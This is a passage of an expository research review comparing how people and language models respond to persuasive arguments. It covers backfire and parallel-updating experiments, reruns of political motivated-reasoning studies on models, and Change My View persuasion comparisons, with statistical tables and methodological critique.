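People can judge evidence unevenly without wanting a particular answer. A student with good grounds for thinking that executions deter crime may reasonably doubt a study that finds otherwise. *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* (Benoît and Dubra, 2016) argues that even polarization is consistent with unbiased evaluation of evidence.

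The claim that arguments backfire rests more on later work, which *Confronting Core Issues* (Velez and Liu, 2024) reviews. In 2006, Taber and Lodge showed students impassioned arguments from both sides on gun control and affirmative action, and many reported stronger attitudes afterwards. In 2010, Nyhan and Reifler found that correcting a false claim about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq strengthened the belief among some conservatives. In a follow-up analysis, they found this effect only among those who rated Iraq as the country's most important issue.

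### Opposed groups moving the same way

The 1979 experiment relied on students' own descriptions of how their views had changed. This is a weak measure because people may feel that their convictions have grown stronger even if they would give the same rating before and after. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies to test how general the result was, and found polarization on capital punishment in this kind of self-report. According to Velez and Liu, the polarization did not reappear when researchers measured attitudes directly. Kuhn and Lao, in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), concluded that mixed evidence sometimes makes moderate views more extreme, but not often.

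*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018) tested for backfire in three larger experiments. Participants reported their views in an earlier survey, then received randomly assigned information.

- On gun control, 2,122 Americans in a nationally representative sample saw graphs suggesting that gun laws reduce deaths and assaults, graphs suggesting the opposite, or nothing. The experiment began about ten days after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando.
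- On the minimum wage, 1,169 workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, watched two videos. Both argued for an increase, both argued against it, or there was one of each. A further group watched neutral videos.
- On capital punishment, 686 Mechanical Turk workers read two reports adapted from the 1979 materials. Each report found that executions reduce crime, that they increase it, or that the data were inconclusive.

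The table shows how much more people supported the policy after seeing only material in its favour than after seeing only material against it. The figures combine Guess and Coppock's estimates, which adjust for participants' earlier views or background. The participant counts above and one of the capital punishment figures follow the paper's *Errata*.

| Question | Scale | Initial opponents | Initial supporters |
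|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter gun laws | yes/no | 5 points | 8 points |
| Preferred minimum wage | $0 to $25 | $1.30 | $3.10 |
| Raising the minimum wage | 1 to 7 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Support for capital punishment | 1 to 7 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| Belief that it reduces crime | 1 to 7 | 1.02 | 0.96 |

(The gun-law figures are percentage points.)

Although they started with opposed views, both groups moved toward the information on every question, a pattern called parallel updating. Guess and Coppock found that 23 of 24 effects were in the expected direction, 11 of them statistically significant. The exception was a tiny effect on a combined index of gun policy views. Their formal test assumes the 24 effects are independent, which overstates the certainty because many come from the same participants. Even so, the pattern is hard to attribute to chance.

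The two groups' shifts were more alike in direction than in size. Supporters and opponents moved about equally far on whether capital punishment reduces crime, but opponents moved only a third as far on whether they supported it. One possible reason is that someone who objects to executions on moral grounds can accept that they deter murder and still object. On the minimum wage, the two groups moved about equally far on the seven-point scale, but supporters moved more than twice as far when measured in dollars. Supporters averaged above 6 on that scale after watching one video from each side, so they had little room to rise.

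These participants might have been trying to please the researchers, which would resemble sycophancy in a model. Guess and Coppock cannot rule this out, but they cite other experiments in which telling online participants what the researchers expected made little difference.

Alexander Coppock's book *Persuasion in Parallel* (2023) extends the case with original experiments, replications and reanalyses of older data. Velez and Liu summarise it as finding that people move toward the evidence by about the same amount wherever they start. Coppock's experiments left out cues about which group holds which view, which could have removed the motive to resist. However, Velez and Liu cite a 2023 study by Tappin, Berinsky and Rand in which messages remained about as persuasive when people learned that their own party's leader, Trump or Biden, disagreed.

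Factual corrections seldom backfire either. Wood and Porter tested 52 issues in five experiments with more than 10,000 participants and, according to Velez and Liu, could not replicate a backfire effect. Guess and Coppock describe 36 versions of the original design from the same project and mention one case of backfire. These results are weaker evidence about opinions than the experiments with arguments, because people who accept a correction give up a false factual claim rather than a political position.

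### When strong attitudes hardened

In most of these experiments the researchers chose the topics, and many participants may not have cared much about them. Velez and Liu instead asked people to name an issue they cared about deeply and their position on it. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, turned each answer into a rating question and wrote arguments about it. (The later experiments used GPT-3.5.)

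In the first two experiments, people read four one-sentence arguments for their position, four against it, or two of each. The first had 1,782 participants, and the groups' average agreement with their own position differed by less than 0.03 points on a seven-point scale. The second had 1,137 usable participants and measured their starting views at least a week before the experiment. Agreement again showed no clear change, but people who read only opposing arguments were slightly less certain than those who read only supporting ones, by 0.13 to 0.17 points on a nine-point scale. Attitudes didn't harden among participants who were told not to worry about accuracy and to focus on what each statement meant to them given their existing beliefs.

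The third experiment replaced the short arguments with a paragraph of passionate but civil disagreement. People who read it agreed with their own position 0.51 points less on the seven-point scale than people who read an unrelated text. That is a large effect for one paragraph on an issue the reader had named as important.

Hardening was difficult to detect in these experiments because most people were already at or near the top of the scales. In the first experiment, average certainty was 97 out of 100. For the fourth, Velez and Liu developed two scales with more room at the top to measure people's willingness to defend their position in settings such as a campus speech and their willingness to bear costs for it. They also told the model to attack. A supporter of free public college, for example, read that the idea was "absolutely absurd" and that it was time to "stop expecting handouts".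 Among 2,017 participants, these attacks raised willingness to defend the position by 0.19 points and willingness to bear costs by 0.18.

The fifth experiment, with 1,922 participants, compared civil and hostile arguments. Hostile arguments again raised willingness to bear costs, by 0.20 points, but no longer raised willingness to defend the position. Civil arguments reduced willingness to defend it by 0.22 points. They also appeared to raise willingness to bear costs by 0.09 points, but this increase could be due to chance, as could the difference between it and the increase from hostile arguments. People therefore hardened in response to hostile arguments in both experiments, but the evidence that hostility itself was the cause is weaker. Both measures also concern what people are prepared to do, and someone who has just read an insult may be keener to speak up without holding a more extreme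 view.

The model experiments so far have mostly used civil arguments, such as Cisneros-Velarde's plain statements and MILLSTONE's debate summaries. The closest human comparison is therefore with civil arguments, which moderated people's attitudes or left them unchanged.

### Finding an argument weak and moving anyway

Velez and Liu's participants treated opposing arguments more harshly than supporting ones. In the first experiment, about 9% of written responses to supporting arguments were dismissive, compared with 25% of responses to opposing ones. In the second, participants rated arguments against their own position as weaker, but reading those arguments still made them less certain.

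These results are compatible because people can discount an argument without ignoring it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader is 80% sure that capital punishment deters crime, or odds of 4 to 1. Taken at face value, an opposing study would divide those odds by 3, but the reader distrusts it and divides them by only 1.5. The odds fall to about 2.7 to 1, or 73%, so the reader has moved toward its conclusion despite judging the study weak. The study would backfire only if it counted as evidence for the reader's own side, perhaps because it prompted some good counterarguments.

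If the same person also reads a supporting study and accepts it in full, the odds triple to 12 to 1, and the discounted opposing study then lowers them to 8 to 1, or 89%. Someone who starts at 20% with the opposite bias would end at 11%. Biased assimilation can therefore move people further apart when they read both sides, as Lord and colleagues reported, even if each person would move toward an opposing argument read alone.

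In Guess and Coppock's capital punishment experiment, supporters and opponents didn't diverge after reading one report on each side. Compared with reading two inconclusive reports, this raised belief in deterrence by 0.28 points among supporters and 0.30 among opponents, although only the opponents' increase was statistically significant. Perhaps these participants discounted unwelcome studies too little to make the groups diverge. People may also call an argument weak partly as a way of saying they disagree with it, in which case their ratings would exaggerate how much they discount it.

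### Comparing people with models

A comparison between people and models has to cover the direction and size of the shift in opinion, how much it varies between individuals, whether it depends on prior views and identity, and whether it lasts.

People on opposite sides of an issue usually shift their opinions in the same direction in response to the same argument. A single model has only one baseline opinion per question, so testing for this parallel updating requires either several models that start on opposite sides or many questions on which one model's starting views differ.

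The size of the shift is harder to compare between people and models. Graphs critical of gun laws reduced support for stricter laws by 7 percentage points among people who had favoured them. One-sided arguments moved Claude 3.5 Haiku by about 50 points on historic statues, but that case was especially clear and the model began evenly split. A fair comparison would use the same arguments, question and answer format, and keep the original units. Psychologists often divide a shift by the standard deviation of the answers. The 0.51-point shift in Velez and Liu's study is only 0.26 standard deviations because people's answers vary so much. If one model's repeated ratings had a standard deviation of 0.3, the same shift would be 1.7 standard deviations.

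This is also a problem for comparing spread. Ninety answers from one model are more like one person answering ninety times with no memory of the earlier answers than like ninety people. However, researchers can ask a model the same question with and without an argument as often as they like. Guess and Coppock could see each participant in only one condition, so their averages could hide a few people whose opinions moved against the argument.

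People's prior views seem to matter less than the 1979 experiment suggested, at least for the direction in which their opinions shift. Identity can still move opinions without any argument. In *Us vs Them*, Gennaioli, Schwerter and Tabellini (2026) drew the attention of participants in a US sample of 12,960 to an economic or cultural conflict without giving them any news about it. Disagreement on a range of political issues rose by 8% to 35%. According to *When Beliefs Yield*, people also resist arguments partly because they want to protect their identity. A model has no party membership to protect unless a persona prompt assigns it one.

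Guess and Coppock followed up the minimum wage and capital punishment experiments and found that the shifts in people's opinions lasted at least ten days, though they shrank. Reading a prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so the model returns to its baseline opinion in a new conversation that includes neither the arguments nor any stored memory. Within the same conversation, the arguments remain in the text the model reads, so a shift that lasts through several more questions is not comparable to a person remembering an argument ten days later.

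## Human motivated-reasoning experiments rerun on models

Pate and colleagues reran four political studies from 2013 to 2016 on language models, using the same texts and questions given to the original 8,558 participants. They ran every condition without a persona prompt. The original researchers wanted to produce motivated reasoning, so many conditions vary the participants' reasons to want a particular answer, such as party loyalty, and fewer vary the arguments.

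The paper's January 2026 version covers seven models and mostly reports how little their answers resemble people's. The revision covers ten, and its abstract lists "incorporating provided arguments into opinions" among the behaviours the models share. The four studies don't fully support that claim, which sounds like what MILLSTONE tested with one-sided arguments.

### The four original studies

Pate and colleagues planned to collect 3,574 answers from each model. The smallest human group in any of the studies had 44 people, so the researchers set the smallest condition of each study at 44 answers and scaled the others in proportion. The totals below are sums from their lists of conditions.

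| Study | Conditions | People | Planned answers per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy law | 15 | 1,070 | 775 |
| Fracking and nanotubes | 12 | 2,339 | 557 |
| Drilling and the DREAM Act | 26 | 1,292 | 1,292 |
| Tax cuts and education | 20 | 3,857 | 950 |

In the energy law study, *The Influence of Partisan Motivated Reasoning on Public Opinion* (2014), Bolsen, Druckman and Cook told people about a 2007 US law and asked how much they supported it. Some participants learned that their own party backed the law, some that the other party did, and some that both did, either strongly or weakly. The researchers also told some people that they would later have to justify their party affiliation (a directional goal) and others that they would have to justify their opinion (an accuracy goal). People who expected to justify their affiliation agreed with their party more, but expecting to justify their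 opinion made no difference.

Bolsen and Druckman (2015), in *Counteracting the Politicization of Science*, asked people about fracking and carbon nanotubes, a material made of microscopic carbon cylinders. Scientific information about a technology raised support for it, while a politicised version that cast doubt on the science lowered support. Warnings, corrections and instructions to be accurate all helped counter the doubt.

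The tax and education study is Mullinix's *Partisanship and Preference Formation* (2016). It covered tax cuts and a bill called the Student Success Act, and kept the core information about each the same. Mullinix varied how polarized the parties were, whether the proposal would affect the participant personally, and which party endorsed it, reversing the parties' usual sides in some conditions. These factors all influenced how much people supported the proposals and how strong they found the arguments.

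Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013) varied the arguments themselves in *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation*. They asked about drilling for oil and about the DREAM Act, a bill to give legal status to some immigrants who had come to the US as children. For each issue they had strong and weak arguments in favour, and strong and weak arguments against. "Strong" here means that people find an argument effective, which is different from its being logically sound. Participants read one of four pairings:

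- strong arguments for, strong arguments against;
- strong arguments for, weak arguments against;
- weak arguments for, strong arguments against;
- weak arguments for, weak arguments against.

Each pairing of arguments appeared with no mention of the parties, with party positions but no polarization, or with sharply polarized parties, making 12 conditions per issue. A separate control group gave an opinion without reading any arguments or party positions. Participants who read arguments also rated the effectiveness of each side's arguments from 1 to 7.

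People moved toward their own party's position and rated its arguments as better only in the condition where the parties were polarized. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, summarises the study as finding that partisans in a polarized environment follow their party however strong or weak its argument, and become more confident in the resulting opinion.

Several of these manipulations rely on party loyalty or a personal stake, such as paying a tax or attending a school, which a model without a persona doesn't have. Where a study reported its results by party, Pate and colleagues compared the models with Democrats, reasoning that most models lean left. This is a reasonable choice, but the people in these studies cared which side their party was on, and giving left-leaning answers to policy questions doesn't give a model that loyalty.

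### Both sides in every prompt

The drilling and DREAM study is the only one of the four that varies the strength of arguments on both sides, and it never presents one side alone. If a model's support for drilling rises after it reads the arguments, something in the prompt probably caused the rise, but because the prompt also contained arguments against drilling, this doesn't show that the model follows whichever side it is given. Showing that requires separate one-sided conditions, as in MILLSTONE and Kaur's experiment.

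If a model responds to argument strength, it should support a policy more when the arguments for it are strong and those against it are weak than in the reverse pairing. In the January version, the issue seems to have mattered more than the pairing. For o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mixtral 8x7B, support for drilling rose above the control in almost all conditions, and support for the DREAM Act fell in almost all conditions. Claude 3 Haiku and Qwen2.5-7B also became less favourable to the DREAM Act.

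The models' starting points could explain this. A left-leaning model would begin by opposing drilling and supporting the DREAM Act. After reading a case for each side, it might move toward the middle on both issues, which would match these shifts. This could count as argument uptake, since the model gives some weight to a side it had neglected. However, a model that picks a more moderate number whenever a prompt looks balanced would produce the same results without weighing the arguments.

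The fracking and nanotubes study comes closer to testing each direction separately, because one condition contains supportive science and another contains material meant to undermine it. A model that accepted whatever it was given should become more favourable in the first condition and less favourable in the second. Pate and colleagues' January description mentions no drop in support in the second condition. Support for fracking generally rose when the prompt contained information, and support for nanotubes stayed high whatever the prompt contained.

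This is weak evidence against uptake because the outcome measure is crude. The study counts the percentage of answers at 5 or above on the seven-point scale. A model that always answers 4 before reading the information and 5 afterwards goes from 0% to 100%, while one whose answers fall from 7 to 5 stays at 100%. This matters more for models than for people because a model's repeated answers are very similar. The doubt-raising text is also an imperfect opposing argument because it questions whether the science can be trusted and doesn't necessarily claim that the technology is harmful. A model might use the scientific information and disregard the doubts about it.

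### A correlation that changed sign

Another way to look for uptake is to check whether a model that rates the supporting arguments as more effective than the opposing ones also supports the policy. Pate and colleagues subtracted the average rating of the opposing arguments from that of the supporting arguments, then correlated the difference with opinion across conditions.

The two versions of the paper give very different answers for the drilling and DREAM study.

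| Version | Answer format | Statistic | Drilling and DREAM | Tax and education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January, models | reasons, then a number | Spearman | −0.56 to 0.05 | 0.42 to 0.98 |
| Revision, models | number only | Kendall | 0.38 to 0.77 | 0.19 to 0.66 |
| Revision, people | – | Kendall | 0.79 | 0.90 |

Both statistics compare rankings. A value of 1 means the conditions are in the same order on both measures, and −1 means the orders are reversed. Kendall's values are usually closer to zero for the same data, so the lower figures for tax and education in the revision needn't mean a weaker link. But switching statistics would not normally turn a clearly negative correlation into a clearly positive one.

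The revision has evidence against the more tempting explanation, the change in the prompt. The January prompts asked the models to give their reasoning before the final answer, which might have weakened the link between the opinion and the ratings. The January version didn't test the models without reasoning, but an appendix to the revision compares the two conditions. When the models gave reasons first, the correlation for drilling and the DREAM Act was still positive, at 0.45 to 0.79.

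The set of models also changed, which may have contributed, but a likelier cause is that the calculations defined "opinion" differently. The caption in the January version refers to the average opinion in each condition, but the text attributes the low correlation to rises and falls from the control. That version also gives no correlation in this study for the two models with too few control answers, although averaging opinions in the other conditions wouldn't require the control. Both details suggest that the January figures used changes in opinion.

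Suppose a model's support for drilling rises from 3 to 4 after it reads the arguments, and its support for the DREAM Act falls from 6 to 5. It rates the arguments against drilling as stronger than those in favour, and the arguments for the DREAM Act as stronger than those against. Its ratings then correlate positively with its final level of support, which is still higher for the DREAM Act, but negatively with the change in support, which was positive for drilling and negative for the DREAM Act. If the revision used levels, the same answers could have produced both results.

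For many of the models, the positive correlation could come entirely from a difference between two issues. With 12 conditions on each issue, a model could support the DREAM Act more than drilling in every condition and also rate the arguments for it more favourably in every condition. Kendall's statistic across all 24 conditions would then average about 0.52 even if the order of the conditions within each issue were random. The corresponding figure for the 20 tax and education conditions is about 0.53. Some of the models' correlations are below these values and some are above.

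The people's figures of 0.79 and 0.90 and the top model figure of 0.77 for drilling and the DREAM Act are too high for that, so opinions and ratings must also have moved together within an issue. The figures don't show whether the opinion or the rating came first. A reader who supports a policy may rate its arguments as strong for that reason, and a model that writes both numbers in one reply can make the second fit the first. Separating these explanations would require correlations within each issue, and preferably ratings and opinions from separate prompts.

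### Weak agreement with people

The January version's main test compares a model's average answer in each condition with the human average. The correlation should be positive if conditions that made people more supportive also made the model more supportive. The table gives Spearman correlations, with a dash where a model gave too few answers.

| Model | Energy law | Fracking and nanotubes | Drilling and DREAM | Tax and education |
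|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.49 | 0.09 | – | 0.26 |
| o3-mini | 0.58 | −0.15 | −0.38 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.40 | 0.02 | −0.61 | −0.08 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | – | −0.15 | – | −0.15 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.56 | 0.37 | −0.23 | −0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.43 | −0.23 | 0.05 |

Only two of the positive correlations, for o3-mini and Mixtral on the energy law, were statistically significant, and neither remained so after correcting for the number of tests. Every correlation in the energy law column is positive, though. The results for the energy law and for fracking and nanotubes come from so few conditions that a correlation must be well above 0.5 to be significant, so they don't rule out a moderate resemblance. The tax and education study has more conditions, and its correlations are mostly close to zero.

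Gemini's −0.61 for drilling and the DREAM Act was significant in the wrong direction. This could happen if arguments pulled the model toward the middle, while party cues pulled Democrats, but not the model, which has no party affiliation, toward their party's position against drilling and for the DREAM Act. A model can therefore match these human averages poorly even if arguments strongly influence its stated opinions.

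Pate and colleagues also checked how often the models matched the human results on whether each condition raised support, lowered it or made no significant difference relative to the control. The models matched in 43% to 71% of the energy law conditions, with Gemini 2.0 Flash highest, and in 17% to 38% of the drilling and DREAM conditions. Choosing among the three outcomes at random would give 33%.

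This check is harder for the models to pass than it appears, because whether a change is significant depends on how much the answers vary, and people's answers vary far more than the models'. With the average standard deviations in the energy law study, human support would have to change by about half a point to count as a rise or fall, while a trivial change of less than 0.02 points would be enough for GPT-4o mini.

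The request for reasons may also have weakened the motivational instructions. The energy law study gave some people an accuracy goal by telling them to expect to justify their opinions, and the January prompts asked for reasoning in every condition. Pate and colleagues reply that explaining an answer differs from having to defend it, citing earlier psychological work on accountability. That distinction holds for people, who may worry about looking foolish in front of an audience, but whether it holds for models is an empirical question.

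### Rating strong and weak arguments

The models resembled people more in how they rated arguments than in their opinions, at least on drilling and the DREAM Act. In the January version, the ratings of six of the seven models on those two issues had a significant positive correlation with the human ratings, from 0.47 for o3-mini to 0.65 for Mixtral and Qwen. Gemini's correlation of 0.36 was not significant. On tax and education, only Claude 3 Haiku had a significant correlation, at 0.50, and the other six ranged from −0.01 to 0.38.

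These moderate correlations don't show that the models could tell a strong argument from a weak one. The models tended to rate the arguments against drilling above those in favour, and the arguments for the DREAM Act above those against. Each side had the stronger arguments equally often, so a rater who judged only strength would have favoured neither side overall. A rater who simply preferred the DREAM Act to drilling could still give ratings that correlated with those of Democrats who shared that preference.

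The researchers checked whether people and models rated the same side's arguments as significantly stronger, or both showed no significant difference. No model matched people in more than half of the conditions in either study. The models agreed with one another more often. On drilling and the DREAM Act, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku gave the same result in all 24 conditions, and other pairs matched in 54% to 92%. Models from different companies thus shared a way of judging these arguments that differed from people's.

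Pate and colleagues describe the models' assessments as inaccurate and advise against relying on models alone to assess arguments. This is fair for anyone who wants to predict which arguments will persuade the public, but it goes too far as a judgment about the arguments themselves, because the models were compared with people's ratings of how effective the arguments were. In the tax and education study, those ratings changed with party endorsements and polarization even though the core information stayed the same, so a model that ignored those cues would score worse.

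### Near-identical answers and missing baselines

In the January version, every model's answers varied much less than people's. The average standard deviation within a condition was as follows.

| Study | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Energy law (1 to 7) | 0.04 to 0.34 | 1.59 |
| Drilling and DREAM (1 to 7) | 0.45 to 0.69 | 1.72 |
| Tax and education (0 to 10) | 0.41 to 1.69 | 3.40 |

GPT-4o mini has the lowest standard deviation, 0.04. A single answer in 50 that differs from the rest by one point would produce a standard deviation of 0.14, so GPT-4o mini must have given the same number every time in most of the energy law conditions, even at its default temperature of 1, which allows some randomness. Its correlation with people depends on the ranking of its condition averages, which is therefore determined by a few stray answers.

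Pate and colleagues call the narrow spread their strongest evidence that models fail to mimic people. The narrow spread is a problem for anyone who wants to replace survey respondents with one model, but it is weaker evidence about reasoning, because one model's repeated answers are not comparable to the answers of many people.

Opt-outs create a more direct problem for measuring uptake. In the January version, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a usable answer to only 6 of 47 control prompts on drilling and none of 47 on the DREAM Act. GPT-4o mini answered 29 of 47 DREAM Act controls. Some responses explained that an AI model has no opinions on these issues. These three gaps were all in control conditions, which contained no arguments. The only other large gap was in one condition of the energy law study, where Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 19 of 48 times.

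These two models usually gave an opinion once the prompt contained arguments, much as Claude Opus 4 did in MILLSTONE. They lacked a proper baseline, so the researchers had to exclude them from the comparison with the control. Even GPT-4o mini's 29 answers may not represent what it would have said in the other 18 cases.

The sample of models is selective for a similar reason. The researchers also ran Mistral 7B and two DeepSeek models, with 7 and 67 billion parameters, but dropped all three because they often gave no number or didn't finish within the length limit. The remaining seven had all come out by early 2025, and most were their makers' smaller or cheaper versions. Their training data may also have included the policies, or even the original studies.

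### Adding an identity

If models lack party loyalty by default, a persona prompt might supply it. *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning* (Dash, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) reports that models given traits such as a political affiliation or a gender reasoned in line with those identities. In the January version of their paper, Pate and colleagues contrast this finding with their own results and suggest that motivated reasoning in models may depend entirely on the persona.

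Studies outside opinion surveys fit that suggestion. Cho (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, gave models roles in legal cases and asked for summaries. The models selected material that suited their role even when told to be balanced. Yongsatianchot and Marsella (2025), in *Investigating Motivated Inference in Large Language Models*, found that models needed explicit guidance to imitate wishful thinking, in which people's hopes influence what they believe.

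But giving models a persona did not reproduce the results of the original political studies. In the revision, Pate and colleagues tested models with demographic information in the prompt, and their answers still did not follow the human pattern.

The two findings can be reconciled, because giving partisan answers is only part of what people did. In the drilling and DREAM study, Democrats and Republicans moved toward their parties only when the parties were polarized. A model told to answer as a Democrat might oppose drilling regardless of what the prompt implied about polarization or how strong the arguments were. Comparing its answers with those of a Republican persona would suggest identity-driven reasoning, but comparing them across conditions would not show the human pattern. The persona might even reduce the arguments' effect by giving the model a fixed position. Testing that would require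 presenting the same arguments with and without a persona, with a baseline for each.

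## The same arguments judged by people and by models

Pate and colleagues compared people's and models' average answers in each experimental condition, which can't show whether the same arguments persuade both. Three research groups have made closer comparisons by giving people and models the same individual arguments. When both rated how plausible an everyday answer was, arguments shifted the models' ratings more than the people's. When models judged whether a reply had changed a particular person's mind, they did only slightly better than chance. After reading a set of comments, some models matched people's average opinion but disagreed with people about which comments were convincing.

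### Arguments about everyday answers

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, took 100 questions from two tests of common sense. One question asks where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. For each question, the researchers kept the correct answer (here "bedroom") and one wrong answer. GPT-4o then wrote a short argument that each answer was plausible and another that it was implausible. Its argument against "bedroom" was that people in many households share a bedroom.

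People in the US and 17 models rated the answers from 1 ("impossible") to 5 ("very likely"). Each answer came with an argument for it, an argument against it, both, or neither. Eight of the models were OpenAI's, ranging from GPT-3.5 to o3-mini, and the other nine included versions of Llama, Mistral and Yi. The table shows how much the average rating differed from the rating without arguments, averaged over the two tests.

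| Answer and argument | People | OpenAI models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, argument for | −0.35 | +0.26 | +0.37 |
| Correct answer, argument against | −1.24 | −1.72 | −1.15 |
| Correct answer, both | −0.70 | −0.57 | −0.34 |
| Wrong answer, argument for | +0.46 | +0.96 | +0.87 |
| Wrong answer, argument against | −0.47 | −0.75 | −0.46 |
| Wrong answer, both | −0.06 | +0.21 | +0.26 |

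Across all answers, people's ratings were 0.91 points higher after an argument for the answer than after an argument against it. The gap was 1.84 points for the OpenAI models and 1.42 for the others, roughly one and a half to two times as large as for people. The prompts may have exaggerated this difference, because they included an instruction to the models to rate each answer "taking into consideration the rationale given".

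Unlike models, people rated correct answers lower after reading arguments for them. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes it seem less certain, since people don't usually bother to defend the obvious. The ratings without arguments came from different participants in an earlier study, who may have rated more generously. That could explain the drop, but not why arguments for wrong answers raised people's ratings of those answers.

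The OpenAI models reacted most strongly to opposing arguments, and Palta and colleagues suspect that they favour text by GPT-4o, another OpenAI model. If so, supporting arguments should also have worked better on them, but these raised ratings by about 0.6 points for both the OpenAI models and the others. The OpenAI models' ratings of correct answers fell further because they started higher. After an opposing argument, both groups gave these answers an average rating of about 2.4.

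This comparison is the most direct of the three because people and models answered the same question about the same text. But it concerns common sense, where people have little personal stake in the answer, so it is weaker evidence about contested opinions.

### Replies that changed a poster's mind

On the Reddit forum Change My View, people post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a "delta" and explains why. Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) collected more than 20,000 of these discussions for *Winning Arguments*, giving researchers a large record of which arguments changed whose minds.

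Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used that collection to test eight models: GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V3, GLM-4.7, MiniMax-M2.5 and two sizes of Qwen2.5. They selected 2,262 posts on which a direct reply earned a delta without further discussion. They paired each winning reply with a randomly chosen losing reply to the same post, which produced 3,016 pairs.

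The models saw one reply at a time. In the first-person version, the prompt told the model that it had written the post and asked whether the reply had changed its view. A "yes" required a complete change or "a substantial adjustment". In the observer version, the model had to predict whether the reply had changed the poster's view.

Chen and colleagues measured agreement between models and posters with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

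kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means two judges agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. Because half of the replies in this experiment had won a delta, chance agreement is 50% however often a model says "yes". Kappa then equals the share of winning replies to which the model says "yes" minus the share of losing replies to which it says "yes".

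In the first-person version, kappa ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. So GPT-5.5 accepted winning replies about 18 percentage points more often than losing ones. Its answer matched the poster's on 59% of replies, compared with 54% for GPT-4o mini.

All eight models had similar error rates, between 41% and 46%, but they made different kinds of error. Chen and colleagues sort them into three profiles:

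- Resistant models (GPT-4o mini, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen and GLM-4.7) more often rejected a winning reply than accepted a losing one.
- Receptive models (Gemini, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.5) more often accepted a losing reply.
- MiniMax-M2.5 was neutral, with almost equal numbers of each error. It was also erratic, and gave the same answer in all three repeated runs on only 58.5% of replies.

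The published error rates imply that GLM-4.7 accepted the fewest replies (32%) and Gemini the most (80%). These two models also had the lowest agreement of any pair of models, with a kappa of 0.190, even though the figures imply that Gemini accepted about 97% of the replies that GLM-4.7 accepted. They seem to differ mostly in how readily they accept replies, and much less in which replies they favor. Other pairs of models reached a kappa of up to 0.548, far above any model's agreement with the posters.

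### How well could anyone do?

Chen and colleagues didn't give their task to human judges, so low agreement with posters doesn't show that models judge arguments differently from how other people would. There is reason to expect that people would struggle with the task too.

In a pilot study by Tan and colleagues, people did no better than guessing at telling which of two posters was open to persuasion. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) reports that political professionals predicted the effects of 172 campaign messages no better than laypeople did. Neither group did much better than chance, according to Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin*.

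The task is also hard for software trained to do it. Tan and colleagues trained a classifier on how the wording of each reply related to the wording of the post. Given two similar replies to the same post, it picked the winner 65.1% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable to GPT-5.5's 59%, because GPT-5.5 was given one reply at a time and had no training on the forum's results. Still, it suggests that the highest achievable accuracy is low.

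In *Change My View?*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) asked two Llama 3.1 models to forecast, partway through a discussion, whether the poster would award a delta. Both models did slightly worse than a forecast based only on how often deltas occur, even after the researchers rescaled the models' forecasts to fit the data better.

The deltas are also an imperfect record of persuasion. A losing reply may have gone unread, or may have persuaded the poster only after further discussion. Posters might not award a delta for a small change in their view, and a poster who finds five replies equally good might reward only one.

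### What moves people and what moves models

Chen and colleagues also looked for features that made a reply more likely to succeed. They ran one regression on the posters' decisions and another on the first-person judgments of all eight models. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means replies with more of a feature succeeded more often, other features being equal, and a ratio below 1 means they succeeded less often. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

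| Feature of the reply | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.46* | 1.36* |
| Links to other pages | 1.16* | 1.11* |
| Different vocabulary from the post | 1.15* | 0.91* |
| Definitive words such as "certainly" | 1.07* | 1.01 |
| Bullet points or numbered lists | 1.06 | 1.05* |
| "We" and "our" | 1.03 | 0.90* |

Length was the strongest cue for both people and models, and links helped with both. The clearest difference was in vocabulary. Replies that used words the poster hadn't did better with people and worse with models.

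Earlier work fits this result for both people and models. Tan and colleagues found that a difference in wording from the original post was the best single predictor of an argument's success with people, but they used the same forum data, so this is not independent confirmation. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) reports that when answering a question, LLaMA-2 Chat and most of the other models favoured paragraphs that resembled the question, while readability made no difference. GPT-4 was an exception. The preference for familiar wording could reflect relevance, but it could also come from the kind of copying that might partly explain why models adopt arguments from a prompt.

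People also responded to confident language more than models did. This is consistent with *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), which lists greater conviction, less hedging and greater length among the likely reasons that model-written messages persuaded people more than human-written ones.

The odds ratios for lists are nearly identical for people and models, although Chen and colleagues conclude that models favour surface formatting more than people do. The result is significant only for models because the regression for models contains eight times as many judgments as the one for people.

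They also report that long posts made models much harder to persuade than people. This comparison is unfair because every post in the data has as many winning replies as losing ones, so a post's length can't by itself predict whether a reply won. But a model could reject both replies to a long post. The same problem affects their finding that models, but not people, were easier to persuade when the post used "I" and "my" often.

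#### Emotion and credibility

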